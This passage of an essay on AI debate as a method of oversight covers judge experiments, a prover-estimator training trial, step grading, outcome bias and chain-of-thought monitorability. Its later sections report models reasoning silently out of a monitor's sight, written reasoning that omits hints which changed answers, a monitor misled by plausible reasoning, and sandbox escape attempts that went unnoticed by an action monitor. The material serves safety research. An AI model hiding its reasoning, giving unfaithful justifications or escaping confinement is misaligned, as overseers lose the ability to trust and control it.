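| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Maths | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Maths | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
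| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Maths | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first five rows. But in the fifth, the judge did just as well when it read only the solution, so debate merely avoided the harm that a long one-sided defence had done. The judges that gained nothing tended to summarise the arguments instead of checking them, and when they did check, they made basic arithmetic mistakes.

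A commenter objected that macro-F1 could favour debate automatically, because a judge who accepts almost everything scores worse on it than one who accepts half, even if both are guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which were also higher for debate in the same five rows, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. The effect is real, but for the larger Qwen pair on mathematics it is much smaller than the difference in macro-F1 suggests.

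Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge is capable enough to check what the critic says. Even the better judges seem to have relied heavily on the critic, though. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge did well in about 88% of cases when the critic was right but only 47% when the critic was wrong. They suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, despite instructions to verify the solution for itself.

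That description seems slightly too harsh. A judge who always followed the critic would score 100% when the critic was right and 0% when it was wrong, but this one resisted a mistaken critic almost half the time. The questions that critics get wrong are also likely to be harder for judges. Still, the accompanying paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reports that changing the judge's size and instructions noticeably changed its scores in consultancy, while its scores in debate stayed within 0.014. We would expect this if the critic largely determined the verdict.

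A judge who can't recognise good reasoning can still reach correct verdicts by relying on the critic, as long as the critic is honest and capable. Elasky and colleagues' critic gained nothing by misleading the judge, but Bob in the DeepMind experiment received a reward every time he misled the judge.

### A trial of prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, an estimator gives probabilities for a prover's subclaims instead of pointing to a flaw. This form of debate has the strongest theoretical protection against obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play it. They used questions from a reading comprehension test with passages several thousand words long. A much stronger model, instead of a person, decided whether the last subclaim was true.

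The researchers trained the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, following the theory's suggestion that the estimator should adapt faster. They trained the estimator with a Brier penalty to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger model's verdicts.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. In one sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had access to the passage. The prover's subclaims also drifted away from the claims they were meant to support.

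Guan and Hou call this a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can achieve, and say that it isn't merely a problem of scale. Their evidence that scale isn't the whole problem is weak. Most of the experiments used a model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They also tried models with three and eight billion, but the largest took four days for 120 rounds of training. They themselves list model size among the likely causes.

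The experiment also didn't test the protection against obfuscation. The debates were shallow, and nobody planted hidden flaws or measured whether the prover concealed any. A prover that can't split a question coherently can't build an obfuscated argument. The result does show that training may not produce the good estimator that the theorem guarantees, since even direct training on the correct verdicts didn't produce one here.

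### Correct verdicts and good reasoning

All of these experiments measured whether answers or verdicts were correct. None tested whether a judge could recognize a careful argument when its answer was wrong. Under the rules of the DeepMind experiment, an excellent attempt with one slip at the end deserved no reward, even though a lucky guess with a confident explanation deserved full reward.

Kenton and colleagues note that this rule also makes judging harder. Suppose Bob finds a real flaw in Alice's solution. Flawed reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer, so the judge can't reject the solution just because of the flaw. It may have to solve the problem itself, which is the work that debate was supposed to save. If the judge could instead reject any solution with a serious flaw, finding one would be enough to decide the debate.

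Researchers outside debate have graded reasoning separately from answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared rewarding a model for correct final answers with rewarding it for correct steps, on school-level problems. Both methods produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but getting the reasoning right required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. In the best system, 3.4% of correct answers had faulty reasoning, down from 14% in earlier work.

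At the earlier rate, about one in seven solutions with correct answers had faulty reasoning, and a judge who looked only at answers would have given those solutions full marks. This is the same mistake as rewarding the debater who read only the programmers' comments and happened to be right.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found that grading steps can also lead to better answers. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder mathematics problems. The researchers trained a model on these labels to score solutions step by step, then used it to choose among many attempts at each problem. The chosen solution was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% when the scoring model was trained only on whether final answers were right.

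Step grading catches bad reasoning that reaches a right answer, but it doesn't address good reasoning that reaches a wrong one. The second case hardly arises in these problems, because a complete derivation with no false steps can't end in a false conclusion. It arises all the time in the search for a memory bug, where every step in the debater's report may be accurate and the program may still have a bug.

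A grader who checks only whether steps are correct also learns little about whether they were worth taking. A debater could spend its hour on the routines least likely to contain a bug and describe each one accurately. The grader would find no false steps, even though the search was poor. To assess the search, the grader would have to score each choice of step against what the debater knew at the time.

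### Judging decisions by their outcomes

People are not naturally good at this kind of grading. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked students to rate other people's decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. In some descriptions the operation succeeded, and in others the man died.

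With the operation, the man had a 92% chance of living to 70 and an 8% chance of dying at 55, so he could expect to live to 0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 55 = 68.8, compared with 65 without it. Participants understood that they had all the relevant information the physician had, so the outcome told them nothing new about the quality of the decision. Yet across five studies, covering medical decisions and gambles for money, they rated the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when things turned out well. Those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings.

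Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first of these studies with 692 people recruited online and found the same bias. The bias appeared even among participants who said outcomes should be ignored.

In a real debate, the judge usually doesn't know the outcome, so the bias can't affect the verdict directly, but it could still affect how the judge learns. If people grade old searches to teach a model what a good search looks like, and they already know which programs had bugs, they will tend to mark down careful searches that missed a bug and excuse careless ones where there was nothing to find. A model trained on those grades would learn the same bias.

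Hiding the outcomes from the graders would prevent this, but it would also withhold some relevant information, since a missed bug is slight evidence of carelessness when the grader can't see everything the debater did. Graders could instead grade the search before learning the outcome and again afterward. The difference between the two grades would show how much the outcome changed their minds.

### Reasoning that leaves no record

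Both step grading and a fair assessment of a search depend on a record of what the debater did. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it often writes out before answering, seems the obvious record to use, but it may be incomplete because recent models can do a growing amount of reasoning without writing it down. In the DeepMind debates, neither the judge nor the opponent could see the chain of thought.

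In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute and find that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. One test asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the test could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

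This trend will probably continue. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied its causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026). They found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, can also make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. They describe both abilities as imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor through its reasoning, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way.

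A written chain of thought can also leave out what determined the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic gave two 2025 models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Other researchers have since argued that leaving out a hint doesn't always make the written reasoning unfaithful, because the hint may visibly shape the steps without being named.

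More text can make a judge worse. In a simulated security test that Exame reports, one OpenAI model looked for violations in another's records. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Nobody has published the number of records or explained the difference. A plausible explanation in the chain of thought may sometimes persuade the monitor to excuse an action it would otherwise have questioned. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

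A debater can still defend an answer it worked out silently, because the judge only has to assess the argument for that answer. Silent work becomes a problem when the debater claims credit for how it used its hour. A statement like "I considered the copying routine and ruled it out" may describe something the model did, or the model may have written it afterwards because careful debaters say such things.

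Records of actions are more reliable, because a computer can log which files the debater opened and which tests it ran, and the judge can rerun some of the tests. But a judge who sees only actions can still miss things. In the institute's weakest simulated sandbox (an environment meant to confine a model), 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that watched its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The model had its safeguards turned off and refused to try in 64% of the runs, so these figures don't measure how often it would attempt an escape in ordinary use.
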